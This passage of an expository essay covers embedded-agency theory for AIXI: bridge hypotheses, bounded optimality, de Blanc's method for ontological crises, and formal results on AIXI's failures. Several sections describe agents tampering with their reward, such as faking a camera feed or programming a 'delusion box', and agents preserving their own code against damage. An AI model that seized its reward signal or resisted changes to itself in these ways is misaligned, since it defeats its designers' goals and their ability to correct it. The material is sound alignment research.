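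The hypothesis Cai should prefer depends on how much complexity in the bridge counts relative to complexity in the laws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first hypothesis needs 30 bits for its laws and 5 for its bridge, while the second needs 15 and 25. If all bits count equally, the totals are 35 and 40, so the first is 2^5 = 32 times as likely. If bits in the bridge count half, the totals are 32.5 and 27.5, so the second is 32 times as likely. According to Bensinger, an agent that penalizes complicated bridges too little can believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. An agent that penalizes them too much will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own sensations.

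A commenter answered that AIXI already has bridges. Any program that simulates a world and prints AIXI's percepts must include a part that finds the right machine in that world and reads off its inputs. Solomonoff's weighting counts every bit of the program equally, so a bit of complexity in the bridge counts the same as a bit in the world model. This is a good answer for sensation, but Bensinger also wanted bridges that connect a decision to the movement that follows it, and a computation to the transistors that carry it out. For example, an agent that can sense how much memory it is using learns that the universe contains a copy of it with at least that much memory. AIXI's programs do not need a bridge from its decisions to its hardware, because they receive its actions as inputs.

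Bensinger also did not think programmers could simply write the correct bridge into the machine. Programmers are not certain how its internal states arise from physics, and the correct bridge would change if someone replaced the hardware.

In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* Bensinger admitted that bridge hypotheses are "extremely awkward". A permanent line between physical hypotheses and bridges may be in the wrong place, the complexity penalties on the two sides may not match, and a scheme that suits one brain may fail after somebody extends its visual cortex onto new hardware. A bridge is in effect the kind of decoding that Putnam and Chalmers argued about, except that the agent has to learn it. One commenter hoped that penalizing a bridge's length might rule out decodings that find a mind in a rock, since they are very long. But Bensinger gave no formula for this penalty and did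 not define what makes a bridge correct. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later theory, tries to define directly what it means for a universe to run a program.

### The Heating Up game

Soares also asked for a naturalized version of Hutter's problem, in which the agent acts as well as predicts. He illustrated the need for it with a game in which the agent can take one prize from a box or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking the box takes a lot of computation because the agent has to reverse a hash, that is, find an input that a scrambling function turns into a given output. The box contains a thermometer and destroys its contents if the agent gets too hot. The agent gets 1 for taking a single prize, 10 for cracking the box, and 0 for overheating, whatever it does afterwards.

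Soares stated without proof that no environment in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence can represent this game. This follows because the reward an agent earns in their environments depends only on the actions it takes in response to its percepts. Two programs that always give the same actions for the same percepts therefore earn the same reward in every environment. Suppose one program takes one prize immediately, and another does a billion steps of pointless arithmetic, ignores the result, and then takes one prize. They compute the same function, but the game gives the first program, which stays cool, a reward of 1 and the second, which runs hot, a reward of 0. No environment in the measure can give both rewards for the same function, so none can represent the Heating Up game. (Legg and Hutter cap total reward at 1, but dividing the game's rewards by 10 doesn't affect the argument.)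 The same argument applies to the Precommitment game, in which the reward depends on what is in the robot's registers.

This theorem about the measure shows that we can't infer from a high score how well an agent would do in the game. It doesn't show that AIXI would do badly.

Making heat a second output, so that the agent produces an action and a temperature each turn, would fit the game to the measure's format but would not repair the measure. The measure lets an agent be any function, so the best agent would crack the box and stay cold, even if no hardware could do both. The measure would also have to restrict agents to the combinations of action and heat that some program on some machine can produce.

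Soares thought the game also raised the question of what the agent "could have done". If a deterministic agent is part of a deterministic world, only one action is consistent with the facts, and it isn't clear what would have happened if the agent had done something else.

*Embedded Agency* shows how badly this can go wrong, using the example of an agent that must choose between $5 and $10. The agent knows its own source code and looks for proofs about the consequences of its actions. It takes the $5 if it proves "if I take the $5, I get 5, and if I take the $10, I get 0". Suppose a proof exists. An agent that searches for long enough will find it and take the $5, so the first half of the statement is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if the statement is provable, it is true.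 By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this implication can also prove the statement itself. The proof therefore exists, and the agent takes the $5.

### Scoring programs instead of functions

Russell and Subramanian proposed scoring programs in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, twenty years before Soares's paper. Their architecture M is a machine that can run any program from a finite set. In each time step, M runs the program a little further and produces an action, which may be a null action if the program is still computing. Running a program l on M therefore determines which actions follow from which percepts, and when. The program's value V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of the resulting history in a set of environments E with given probabilities. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher value.

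They explain the point with chess. The function that always plays the best move is well defined, but a program that searches the whole game tree does not compute it under tournament conditions because it runs out of time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only 2^(2^26) programs. At least one must have the best expected result, so some program the machine can run always meets the definition.

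In simple cases one can find the best program. Suppose an agent has three procedures for choosing an action, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the deadline is at 6 seconds. Russell and Subramanian prove that with a known deadline it is best to run only the most valuable procedure that finishes in time, here the 5-second one. If the agent ran the 2-second procedure first as a precaution, the 5-second procedure would not finish until 7 seconds, and the agent would be left with the answer worth 0.2.

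The Heating Up game becomes a problem of this kind once its details are specified. Suppose a million inputs are equally likely to open the box, a program can only try them one by one, and the agent overheats if it tries more than 1,000.

| Program | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Takes one prize immediately | 1 |
| Searches until it can crack the box | 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 |
| Tries 1,000 inputs, then takes one prize if none has worked | 0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 1 = 1.009 |

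The third program is the best of these, and a program that reversed the hash faster would do better still. The table compares different programs in the same machine, so nobody has to ask what a given program would have done if it had acted against its own code.

In Russell and Subramanian's definition, a program affects the environment only through its actions and their timing. This is enough if each attempt takes one time step, because the heat limit then works like a deadline. But if two programs take the same actions at the same times and heat the chip differently, the definition gives them the same value. To handle that case, the definition must be changed so that the architecture outputs heat to the environment along with the action. The problem is still well posed after this change, because there are finitely many programs, each with a definite expected payoff.

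Bounded optimality avoids Soares's open questions by taking their answers as given. A designer supplies the environments, their probabilities and the utility function. The designer doesn't need to define "embed", because every environment has a slot for the machine and every program runs on the same machine. The architecture is also fixed, so an anvil can't break it and the agent can't rebuild it. *Embedded Agency* makes the general point that being able to imagine different agents in the same situation means someone has already divided the world into an agent and a remainder with a hole in it, "which is most of the work". Soares made a similar complaint about Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's space-time embedded intelligence, a 2012 definition whose user must supply a distribution over environments.

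The problem of which program a designer should install is therefore precise and close to the one Soares wanted. It does not cover how an agent that does not know the probabilities, the machine or the slot should learn about them.

### Was it one problem?

A commenter on one of Bensinger's posts suspected that updateless decision theory had already solved the problem he was describing. In that theory, an agent chooses whichever complete rule for mapping observations to actions would have looked best in advance. It can do this by proving statements of the form "if my program follows this rule, that universe turns out in such a way". While proving them, it would discover which transistors depend on its program, so it would not need a separate bridge hypothesis.

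Yudkowsky granted that this might deal with one aspect of bridging, but listed problems it left open, including the prior over universes, how to recognise computations in a universe that are equivalent to one's own, how to reason about physical laws and everyday objects together, how to modify oneself, and how to learn when no events are marked in advance as sensations. The commenter replied that this was much broader than the problem in Bensinger's posts, and asked whether solving all of it wouldn't get us most of the way to a general AI.

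Yudkowsky answered that naturalized induction was only one small aspect of building an AI. Bensinger said that it means defining an AI's prior on the assumption that the AI is a physical process like any other, and that it overlaps with many other problems. He added that people might not need to solve it to build an unsafe AI. For a safe AI, he believed Yudkowsky saw the largest hurdle as giving a self-modifying agent stable goals that people can specify, and he noted that this may depend on things that have little to do with the AI being physical. These answers explain why the list is long but don't give a way to tell whether a proposed solution covers it. Solomonoff's problem did not have this difficulty, because his formula determines what a solution has to maximize.

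*Embedded Agency*, which first appeared in 2018, broke up the list. It starts from four ways an embedded agent differs from AIXI. The agent has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of the same sort of parts as everything else. These differences suggest four areas of research: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation (making sure a more capable successor, or one's own future self, still serves one's goals) and subsystem alignment (keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole). The areas overlap, and the essay does not present them as separate problems.

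| Earlier demand | Place in *Embedded Agency* |
|---|---|
| Environments that include the real one | World-models: realizability |
| Reasoning about a world too large to compute | World-models: logical uncertainty |
| Treating one's own existence as evidence | World-models: anthropic reasoning |
| Connecting physical laws with everyday objects | World-models: multi-level models |
| Finding the things that a goal refers to | World-models: ontological crises |
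| Learning about a world that includes oneself | World-models: naturalized induction |
| Knowing what would happen if one acted differently | Decision theory |
| Improving oneself without losing one's goals | Robust delegation |

Subsystem alignment has no counterpart in Soares's paper. Naturalized induction, once the name for most of the list, now covers only learning world-models that include the learner. *Embedded Agency* discusses it in a few paragraphs. It mentions bridge hypotheses but questions whether they have the right structure, since babies do not seem to learn by first imagining a world from outside and then looking for themselves in it. It does not propose a set of environments, a score or a distribution.

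## What is an ontological crisis, and how does AIXI avoid having one?

Ontological crises concern an agent's goals, whereas naturalized induction concerns its beliefs. The problem of ontological crises was better developed from the start, because a short paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), supplied a definition, a proposed method and a worked example. The paper considers an agent with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how good it is. This function refers to states or objects in the agent's model of the world, which de Blanc calls its ontology. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the function may no longer apply to anything, and the agent has to resolve this before it can make plans.

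The utility function U assigns a number to each state in the old ontology, O₀. The agent now believes in O₁, which has different states, so U is undefined for all of them.

De Blanc describes an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent's programmers can write the goal in terms of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all, so it can no longer tell how good any state is.

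Physicists went through the same change and kept measuring temperature. *Embedded Agency* suggests that people's values often survive such changes because they do not refer to the lowest level of description. But this only helps an agent that has several levels of description and knows how they connect. De Blanc's agent has only one level, and its goal refers to that level.

### A goal that never needs translating

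AIXI avoids the crisis because its goal is a sum of rewards, and a reward is part of a percept. Suppose that for a thousand turns the program with the most weight simulates atoms, and then a program that simulates quantum fields gains more weight. The two programs may have no internal structure in common, but both print a reward every turn in the same format, so AIXI can still add them up. De Blanc describes this as sidestepping the problem, since the set of possible percept sequences is part of the ontology that does not change.

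He found it unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for what the agent's builders want. Bensinger later called this complaint preference solipsism. Soares made the same argument using the example of an agent that watches a video stream and gets a reward only when smiling human faces appear on it. If the agent is good at collecting reward, he argued, it will very likely put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. He thought punishing such interference might only delay it.

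This is a forecast of what the agent would do, and Soares did not prove it. Part of the argument doesn't depend on the forecast. Imagine two futures, one in which people smile at the camera and one in which a photograph produces exactly the same video. Any goal that depends only on percepts must value both futures equally, so it cannot favor the real people. The agent's choice then depends on which future is easier to bring about. Better sensors make a fake harder to produce, but they don't give the agent any reason to prefer real people when a good enough fake is still easier to produce.

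Designers are also bad at guessing what will be easy. Soares cites an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic search, which varies and selects designs automatically, to produce an oscillating circuit. The resulting circuit used tracks on its board as a radio that picked up and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers.

### Counting diamonds

Someone who gives up the reward signal has to state a goal about the world and find the things it refers to in the agent's model. MIRI's standard test case is maximizing diamond. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked for the formula of an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. He picked diamond because it has a precise physical definition, which avoids the difficulty of describing human values. Soares's version of the goal counts the carbon atoms covalently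 bound to four other carbon atoms and sums this number over time.

AIXI's hypotheses do not supply a count of diamonds. Programmers know that each Turing machine's output stands for the bits from a camera, because it has to match them, but they don't know what anything else on the machine's tape stands for. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in a reference work on AI alignment that Yudkowsky started, explains that there is no general rule for getting a number of diamonds from an arbitrary program that predicts well.

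The entry's most extreme example is a program that simulates a universe, locates a superintelligent civilization there, and gets it to predict AIXI's percepts. To learn how much diamond is in AIXI's surroundings, one would have to find the civilization on the tape and decode its thoughts, which might not include a concept of diamond or an estimate of the amount.

Arbital separates two kinds of ignorance here. Programmers may know what diamond is and be unable to find it in the model, or they may not know what diamond is ultimately made of. Carbon atoms have nuclei with six protons, and protons consist of quarks, but quarks may consist of something else. Soares thought that any detailed model of a world with diamonds in it probably has some structure that roughly corresponds to atoms. He expected the correspondence to be convoluted and full of edge cases. (Later theorems about utility functions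 for AIXI, and about natural latents, hidden variables that different models can share under certain conditions, address parts of this problem.)

### De Blanc's method of translation

De Blanc worked with finite state models, which a programmer can read, rather than arbitrary programs. Such a model has a finite number of hidden states. Each turn, it takes in the agent's action and moves to a state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. Each action x has its own table of these probabilities, Tˣ. The model then outputs a sensor reading with probabilities that depend on its current state, which are listed in another table, A. The old and new models have different states but the same actions and sensor readings.

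He then looks for a map φ that takes each *new* state to a probability distribution over old states. The map runs from new to old because the new states are the ones that lack a value. The agent asks which old states a new state resembles and averages their utilities:

U′(new state) = Σ[old states] φ(old state | new state) · U(old state)

De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled. If the models differ only in their labels, φ should match each state with its counterpart, and if the models are nearly the same, φ should approximately do so. He argued that the nearly identical case is the relevant one, because two models of the same reality should resemble each other.

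To measure how close a map comes to this, he introduced a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, though it need not be a true inverse of φ. He required that each model be able to simulate the other. To predict an action's effect in the new model, one can translate the present state into old terms with φ, apply the old model's rule, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. This should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold with the models exchanged, and the two models should also agree about sensor readings.

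Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the disagreement. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ[i] Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ)

It is zero if the two are identical. If one outcome is certain under P, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that Q gave to that outcome, which is Solomonoff's logarithmic score with the sign reversed. An approximation that rules the outcome out therefore costs an infinite amount. De Blanc treats each column of a table as a distribution and adds up the divergences. The maps should minimize

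Σ[x] D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σ[x] D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹)

This differs from the formula printed in his paper, where the two sensor terms are D(A₁‖φ⁻¹A₀φ) and D(A₀‖φA₁φ⁻¹). Those products are not defined in general. In his example, φ⁻¹ has four columns and A₀ has three rows, so φ⁻¹A₀ does not exist. According to his text, A₀ after φ should be close to A₁, and A₁ after φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀, which gives the terms above. It also makes sense not to apply φ⁻¹ to a sensor reading, since both models use the same readings.

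### Four squares become five

The agent in the example believes it is in a corridor of four squares. Each turn it moves left or right, and if it walks into an end wall it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

φ⁻¹ has to spread some of the old squares over several new ones. If it sent each old square to a single new one, it would miss at least one of the five new squares. Some move in the new model leads to that missed square, and the translated prediction would give the move's true result a probability of zero, making the penalty infinite.

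The new middle square causes trouble in the other direction. If φ treats it as the old second square, a move to the right translates well, but a move to the left seems to reach the left wall. If φ treats it as the old third square, a move to the right seems to reach the right wall. The best compromise is to divide it equally between the two old squares.

De Blanc's program started from random maps and kept making small changes that lowered the sum. It found several local optima, where no small change helped. The best result of ten runs gave this φ:

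| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The published φ⁻¹ maps the old second square to the new second square with probability 0.715, and most of the remaining probability goes to the middle square. The mapping for the old third square is the mirror image.

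One can check this against the corrected formula. Suppose φ divides the middle square equally, and φ⁻¹ sends the old second square to the new second with probability p and to the middle with probability 1 − p, and does the mirror image for the old third square. The sensor terms are then zero, and the rest of the sum is smallest when 3/p = 1/(1 − p) + 1/(2 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.71. This is so close to the published figure that the error is probably in the printed formula and not in de Blanc's program.

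De Blanc remarks that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the initial information. This is fair for an agent that starts in the old model, where the two inner squares return to themselves with probabilities of about 0.85 and 0.86. But it overstates the recovery for an agent that starts in the new model, where the middle square returns to itself with probability 0.276 and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours.

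The agent's goal was to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for the old fourth square and 0 for the others. Averaging with φ gives the five new squares the values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent should still go to the right end, the answer de Blanc had thought most plausible beforehand.

However, this goal hardly needed a translation, because the right end is the only square with that sensor reading in either model. An agent that only wanted to *see* the right end would have done the same thing without using an ontology, and so would AIXI.

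A goal of standing on the third square is a harder test, because the two inner squares of the old corridor look the same. U is now 1 for the old third square, and the new values are the third row of the table:

(0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0)

The method gives the new fourth square full value and the middle square about half. In the old corridor, the third square from the left was also the one next to the right end. In the new corridor these are different squares, and the method favors the one next to the right end.

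The translation also changes what the agent does. The agent has to move every turn unless it is against a wall, so in the old model its best option was to alternate between the third square and either neighbour, getting 1 every other turn. In the new model, alternating between the fourth square and the right end gives an average of 0.5 per turn, while alternating between the fourth and the middle gives (1 + 0.496)/2 ≈ 0.75. The agent therefore moves back and forth between the two squares its programmer might have meant. Whether this is a sensible compromise depends on why the programmer chose the third square, which neither model includes.

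### Objections to the method

The first discussion on the forum LessWrong took place under the post *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One reader thought that choosing an ontology involved so many hard philosophical problems that looking for a specific algorithm was "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why de Blanc had used Kullback-Leibler divergence, which changes if the two distributions are swapped, and whether an agent using it would behave erratically when it changed ontologies.

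Part of the answer to the second question is that the asymmetry is useful within each term, where it heavily penalizes a translation that rules out something the other model expects. The whole sum is symmetric between the ontologies, since swapping the models and the two maps leaves it unchanged. Repeated translation can still degrade a goal. If the agent translates its already translated goal back to four squares, the third square is worth about 0.86 and the second 0.13, but the goal of standing at the right end comes back unchanged.

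A later LessWrong post raised two quibbles. The smaller is that the agent shouldn't have to construct φ at all, because the evidence that makes it change its ontology usually suggests a map too. Special relativity, for example, limited velocities and also gave the rule for combining them. For the corridor, this is more than a quibble. If the agent found the fifth square because a screen fell down between the old second and third squares, it would know that the old third square is the new fourth. De Blanc's method doesn't use that knowledge, because it constructs φ only from the structure of the two finished models.

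The larger quibble is that the translated utility function may have the right form but not be what the agent wants. For example, suppose an agent on a line with positions 0 to 9 values position x at x. It then learns that there are really 100 positions, and φ maps each block of ten to one old position. Positions 30 to 39 are now all worth 3, so the agent gains nothing by moving from 31 to 39, but gains a whole point by moving from 39 to 40. The post argues that the agent would want value to rise smoothly.

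A commenter replied that φ is a stochastic map in de Blanc's paper, so the averages can rise smoothly too. For example, if the four old squares in the corridor are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, the published φ makes the five new ones worth 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4, so the value still rises with every step to the right.

The post's own remedy was to choose among all the utility functions that agree with the old one on average, using a prior that favours smooth, symmetric and simple ones. The writer called such criteria meta-preferences, and conceded that naming them doesn't explain how to construct them. The reply deals with the staircase but not with the underlying worry that several translations can fit the old goal equally well.

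Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes the usual examples of these crises because it is fairly obvious what humans would want in them. In a less obvious example from an earlier LessWrong discussion, an agent whose goal is to maximize pleasure over time learns about relativity. At about 87 per cent of the speed of light, a traveller's clock runs half as fast as a clock on the ground. If the agent measures the duration of pleasure by the ground clock, 40 happy years for the traveller count as 80, so it has a reason to launch happy people into space. If it uses each person's own clock and counts only what happens in the next 40 years on the ground, travellers get 20 happy years and everyone else gets 40, so it has a reason to forbid travel. The two clocks agree at everyday speeds, so both ways of measuring pleasure are faithful to the old goal wherever the old physics worked.

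Arbital makes a similar point about diamonds. An agent that discovers neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier, still counts as carbon. Its old goal did not cover this case, so any answer adds to the goal.

### Would an agent ever abandon its ontology?

Another LessWrong commenter denied that an agent of the usual theoretical kind could have such a crisis. If programmers write the agent's prior and utility function in the same ontology, Bayesian updating only moves probability between hypotheses in that ontology and never introduces a new one. When the agent meets facts that don't fit, it becomes more and more confused, or, if its prior is rich enough, it models the new facts within that ontology. Its utility function still applies, though it may no longer correspond to anything its designers cared about.

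Arbital works through a case of the second kind. AIXI-atomic is an imaginary variant of AIXI whose hypotheses are all universes of classical atoms, in a format that lets it count the diamonds directly. It also has a fixed rule for reading its percepts off each simulated universe, so the example sets aside the problem of naturalized induction. When AIXI-atomic sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that atoms have parts. The simplest hypothesis it has left is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling AIXI-atomic's webcam. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe that contains this computer, and nobody knows what it would do in ours.

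The entry adds that AIXI-atomic behaves exactly like an agent that believes in quantum universes but gives every outcome in them the same value. Outcomes with equal value can't affect a choice, so such an agent would also base its choices only on the unlikely worlds where carbon atoms are basic.

The corridor can show both outcomes. An agent that starts at the left end and considers only four-square corridors possible expects to see the right end after three steps. If it doesn't, every hypothesis has probability zero and Bayes's rule gives no answer. If its prior also allows hidden machinery, the agent can suppose that a treadmill under the third square cancels one step of every crossing. It will then predict its percepts perfectly while still believing that the corridor has four squares. Its goal of standing on the third square will still make sense to it, but it will count two real squares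 as the third.

This objection is correct about the agents it describes, which include AIXI because its prior and goal both refer to percepts. De Blanc's own plan for practical use would produce a similar agent. Programmers would specify a utility function for one ontology and have it automatically translated to a family of others before they switched the agent on. The agent would then start with a complete utility function and could change its mind about which ontology was right without a crisis. But the family would have to contain a good enough description of the real world, so the plan depends on something like realizability.

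For an agent with a fixed ontology, the objection therefore moves the problem to the designers, who have to make sure that the goal refers to the right things even if their physics is wrong. An agent that replaces its ontology faces the problem while it is running and needs a procedure for translating its goal. According to Arbital, a practical system is likely to run into trouble well before it discovers new physics, because it may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds without changing its beliefs about what they are made of.

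### What de Blanc left open

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said he hoped to open the subject to further work. The search for maps is too slow for large ontologies, and he had no efficient way to match models with more internal structure. The method doesn't cover continuous models or an agent whose sensors or motors change. It also assumes that a turn lasts equally long in both models. If a turn in the new corridor took half as long and moved the agent half as far, the formula would compare a full step with a half step.

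He also questioned whether the method should start by separating uncertainty about which model is correct from uncertainty about which state the world is in. One could instead put every possibility into one large model, give utilities to only some of its states, and ask the agent to extend them to the rest, but he did not say what rule the agent should use.

Finally, he suggested studying how people do it. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild their preferences. According to a post on the same site, people probably don't have a general procedure to copy. They may mostly keep their everyday ontology and their old values, and consult the new physics only when they need a better prediction.

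Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, credits de Blanc with first defining the problem but argues that it covers several problems that need different methods. In some, the new model describes the same things in more or less detail, as when subatomic physics replaces atomic theory. In others, the level of detail stays the same but the context changes, as when a gesture that is neutral in one culture is an insult in another. Pärnpuu also considers goals whose object turns out not to exist, such as finding a sister the agent never had. De Blanc's method can't show that the object doesn't exist, because each column of φ is a probability distribution and the method must therefore interpret every new state as some mixture of old ones. If all the old states contained a sister, the agent will keep looking for her.

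## Which of AIXI's alleged failures have been proved?

Wyeth and Hutter took up this question because Wyeth had looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent and found none. Some related theorems existed then, and more have been proved since. Most of them concern a modified AIXI or a specially constructed environment, so they prove less than AIXI's critics allege.

### A box that rewrites the agent's percepts

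Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, specified an environment in which an agent like AIXI can take control of its reward channel. They split the environment into an inner environment, which represents the rest of the world, and a delusion box. Each turn, the agent sends an action to the inner environment and a program to the box. The box runs the program on the percept from the inner environment and passes the result to the agent. The initial program leaves percepts unchanged.

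A reward-maximizing agent can program the box to report the highest possible reward, 1, every turn. Whether it does so depends on how confident it is that the box exists. Let P be its probability that there is a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if there is one and it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), which allows for a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

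P > 1/(2 − r̄)

The threshold is 2/3 if honest work brings a reward of 0.5 per turn, and about 0.91 if it brings 0.9. The agent may well switch much earlier, because these thresholds are based on the generous assumption of a perfect reward in all the other worlds.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. This one follows by simple arithmetic once P is given. But they assume the agent has already explored enough to make P as high as the argument requires, and they don't show that AIXI would find the box by itself.

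Agents without a reward signal use the box too. Suppose an agent's goal is to see a certain pattern of observations, and each turn of delay halves the value of reaching it. If the pattern takes ten turns to bring about without the box and three to fake with it, the agent fakes it once P exceeds 2^(3−10), or 1/128. If the goal is instead to predict percepts correctly, the agent programs the box to produce predictable ones. Of the four types of agent that Ring and Orseau considered, only the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many environments as it can, avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the inner environment from percepts that it wrote itself.

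The box is an ordinary computable environment, and nothing in it can change how the agent reasons, so this failure does not depend on the agent being embedded in its environment. The commenter V_V had said the same about reward-seizing.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. The code is stored in the inner environment, and an infinitely fast device outside it runs whatever code is there. Each turn, the agent proposes its next version and the environment returns the version that will run. Their formula replaces AIXI's best action at every later turn with the action that the next version of the code would take. Their agent can therefore foresee that damaged code will choose badly, which removes the fault behind the anvil problem.

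They worked out a special case in which the code is always either the original or a "simpleton" that never changes its action and makes the box report a reward of 0. As long as the original is running, it can use the box to get a reward of 1 every turn. The agent therefore gets full reward exactly when its code is intact, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code, and this includes keeping anvils away from its hardware.

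The argument covers an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau thought it reasonable to expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way, but gave no proof. They also argued that a survival agent that has to learn will sometimes stop exploring. If the environment deletes the agent's code for one turn whenever the agent takes action 0, the agent eventually stops taking that action permanently, so it never finds out whether the deletions would have stopped.

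### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death for AIXI without changing AIXI's formula. AIXI's hypotheses are semimeasures, so the probabilities they assign to the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. The paper defines the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. The agent is only a rule for choosing an action after each percept, so if no percept arrives, it never acts again.

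"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" defines the probability of an agent's death as the probability that its environment produces no further percepts. The paper proves that every policy has the same value under this definition as in a world where the agent instead enters a permanent state with a reward of 0. AIXI therefore values death at 0, although nobody specified that value.

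This makes its behaviour depend on the range of its rewards. Suppose an agent knows that it can either jump off a cliff or stay where it is and get 0.4 per turn. It stays, because death is worth 0. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, staying brings −0.6 per turn, so the agent jumps. Subtracting a constant from all rewards normally makes no difference because it lowers every option equally, but here the value of death stays at 0. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids any action certain to kill it at once if rewards are never negative and some action has positive value. They also prove that it takes such an action whenever it can if all rewards are negative. They tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards to make an agent destroy itself once it is able to, but acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

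AIXI has to learn what is dangerous, but its own survival is misleading evidence. Suppose the agent has a one in ten chance of dying each turn. AIXI's mixture contains the true environment and a safe twin, which produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never ends. The true environment gives survival a probability of 0.9 each turn and the twin gives it a probability of 1, so each turn the agent survives reduces the true environment's weight relative to the twin's by a tenth. After 50 turns, that relative weight is about 1/194 of its initial value. Only the agent's death would favour the true environment over the twin, and the agent can't learn from its own death.

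Martin and colleagues prove that this ratio never rises, and that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying tends to zero whatever the true risk is. An agent that faces a one in ten risk every turn will almost certainly die eventually, so there is no infinite history along which its estimate could converge. But their proof also bounds AIXI's total error relative to the safe twin on the histories that the twin generates, in which the agent always survives.

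Even so, AIXI need not come to think it is immortal. If one action is always safe and another leads off a cliff, an agent that always takes the safe action learns nothing about the cliff from surviving, and it can go on believing that the cliff is deadly. The theorems do not determine what AIXI believes about cliffs or anvils before it has any experience of them, and the anvil problem was about those beliefs.

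They also depend on reading the shortfall as death. Hutter helped propose this reading in *Death and Suicide*, but in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* he and Wyeth report that they know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to coincide with a chance of death. A program can stop printing for reasons unrelated to the agent's hardware. Wyeth and Hutter prefer to treat the shortfall as ignorance, and they consider a cautious rule that assumes the worst continuation.

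Their "perilous" environment shows how much this can matter. Action 1 always brings a reward of 1. Action 2 brings a reward of 2, but half the time it ends the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards in turn t are weighted by 2^−t. If the agent treats the shortfall as death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so it chooses action 1. If it treats the shortfall as ignorance, the worst continuation still brings 1 per turn, because this environment has no lower reward. Always taking action 2 is then worth 1 plus a bonus of 1/3 for the turns in which the full reward arrives, or 4/3, so the agent chooses action 2. Both calculations use the same probabilities, so AIXI's beliefs alone do not determine whether it avoids the risk.

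### Predicting one's own actions

The most direct way to make AIXI part of what it predicts is to apply Solomonoff's method to the whole history, including AIXI's actions, as one sequence. Researchers usually assumed that this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis, so they provided one. They call the resulting agent joint AIXI.

AIXI's hypotheses take actions as inputs, whereas joint AIXI's hypotheses are programs that print actions and percepts in turn. To predict a percept, joint AIXI adds the action it is considering to the history and uses Solomonoff's mixture, M, to predict what follows. It then plans in the same way as AIXI. If the actions are a₁ … aₜ, it gives the percepts e₁ … eₜ the probability

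J(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = M(e₁ | a₁) · M(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · … · M(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ)

Because Joint AIXI's hypotheses predict its actions, each action is evidence about which hypothesis is right. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the first, the agent takes action 1 nine times in ten and always gets a reward of 1. Under the second, it takes action 0 nine times in ten and always gets a reward of 0. The action never affects the reward, so an agent that treats its action as a free input is indifferent between the two actions. Joint AIXI prefers action 1 because, given that action, the first hypothesis is 90 per cent likely. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it would indicate as well as by what it would cause.

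Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI's predictions in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward is the number it chose. AIXI predicts this echo environment well. Its mixture gives the environment some weight w, so the joint probability it gives the correct percepts never falls below w, whatever the actions are. If w is 2^−10, AIXI's total loss never exceeds 10 bits.

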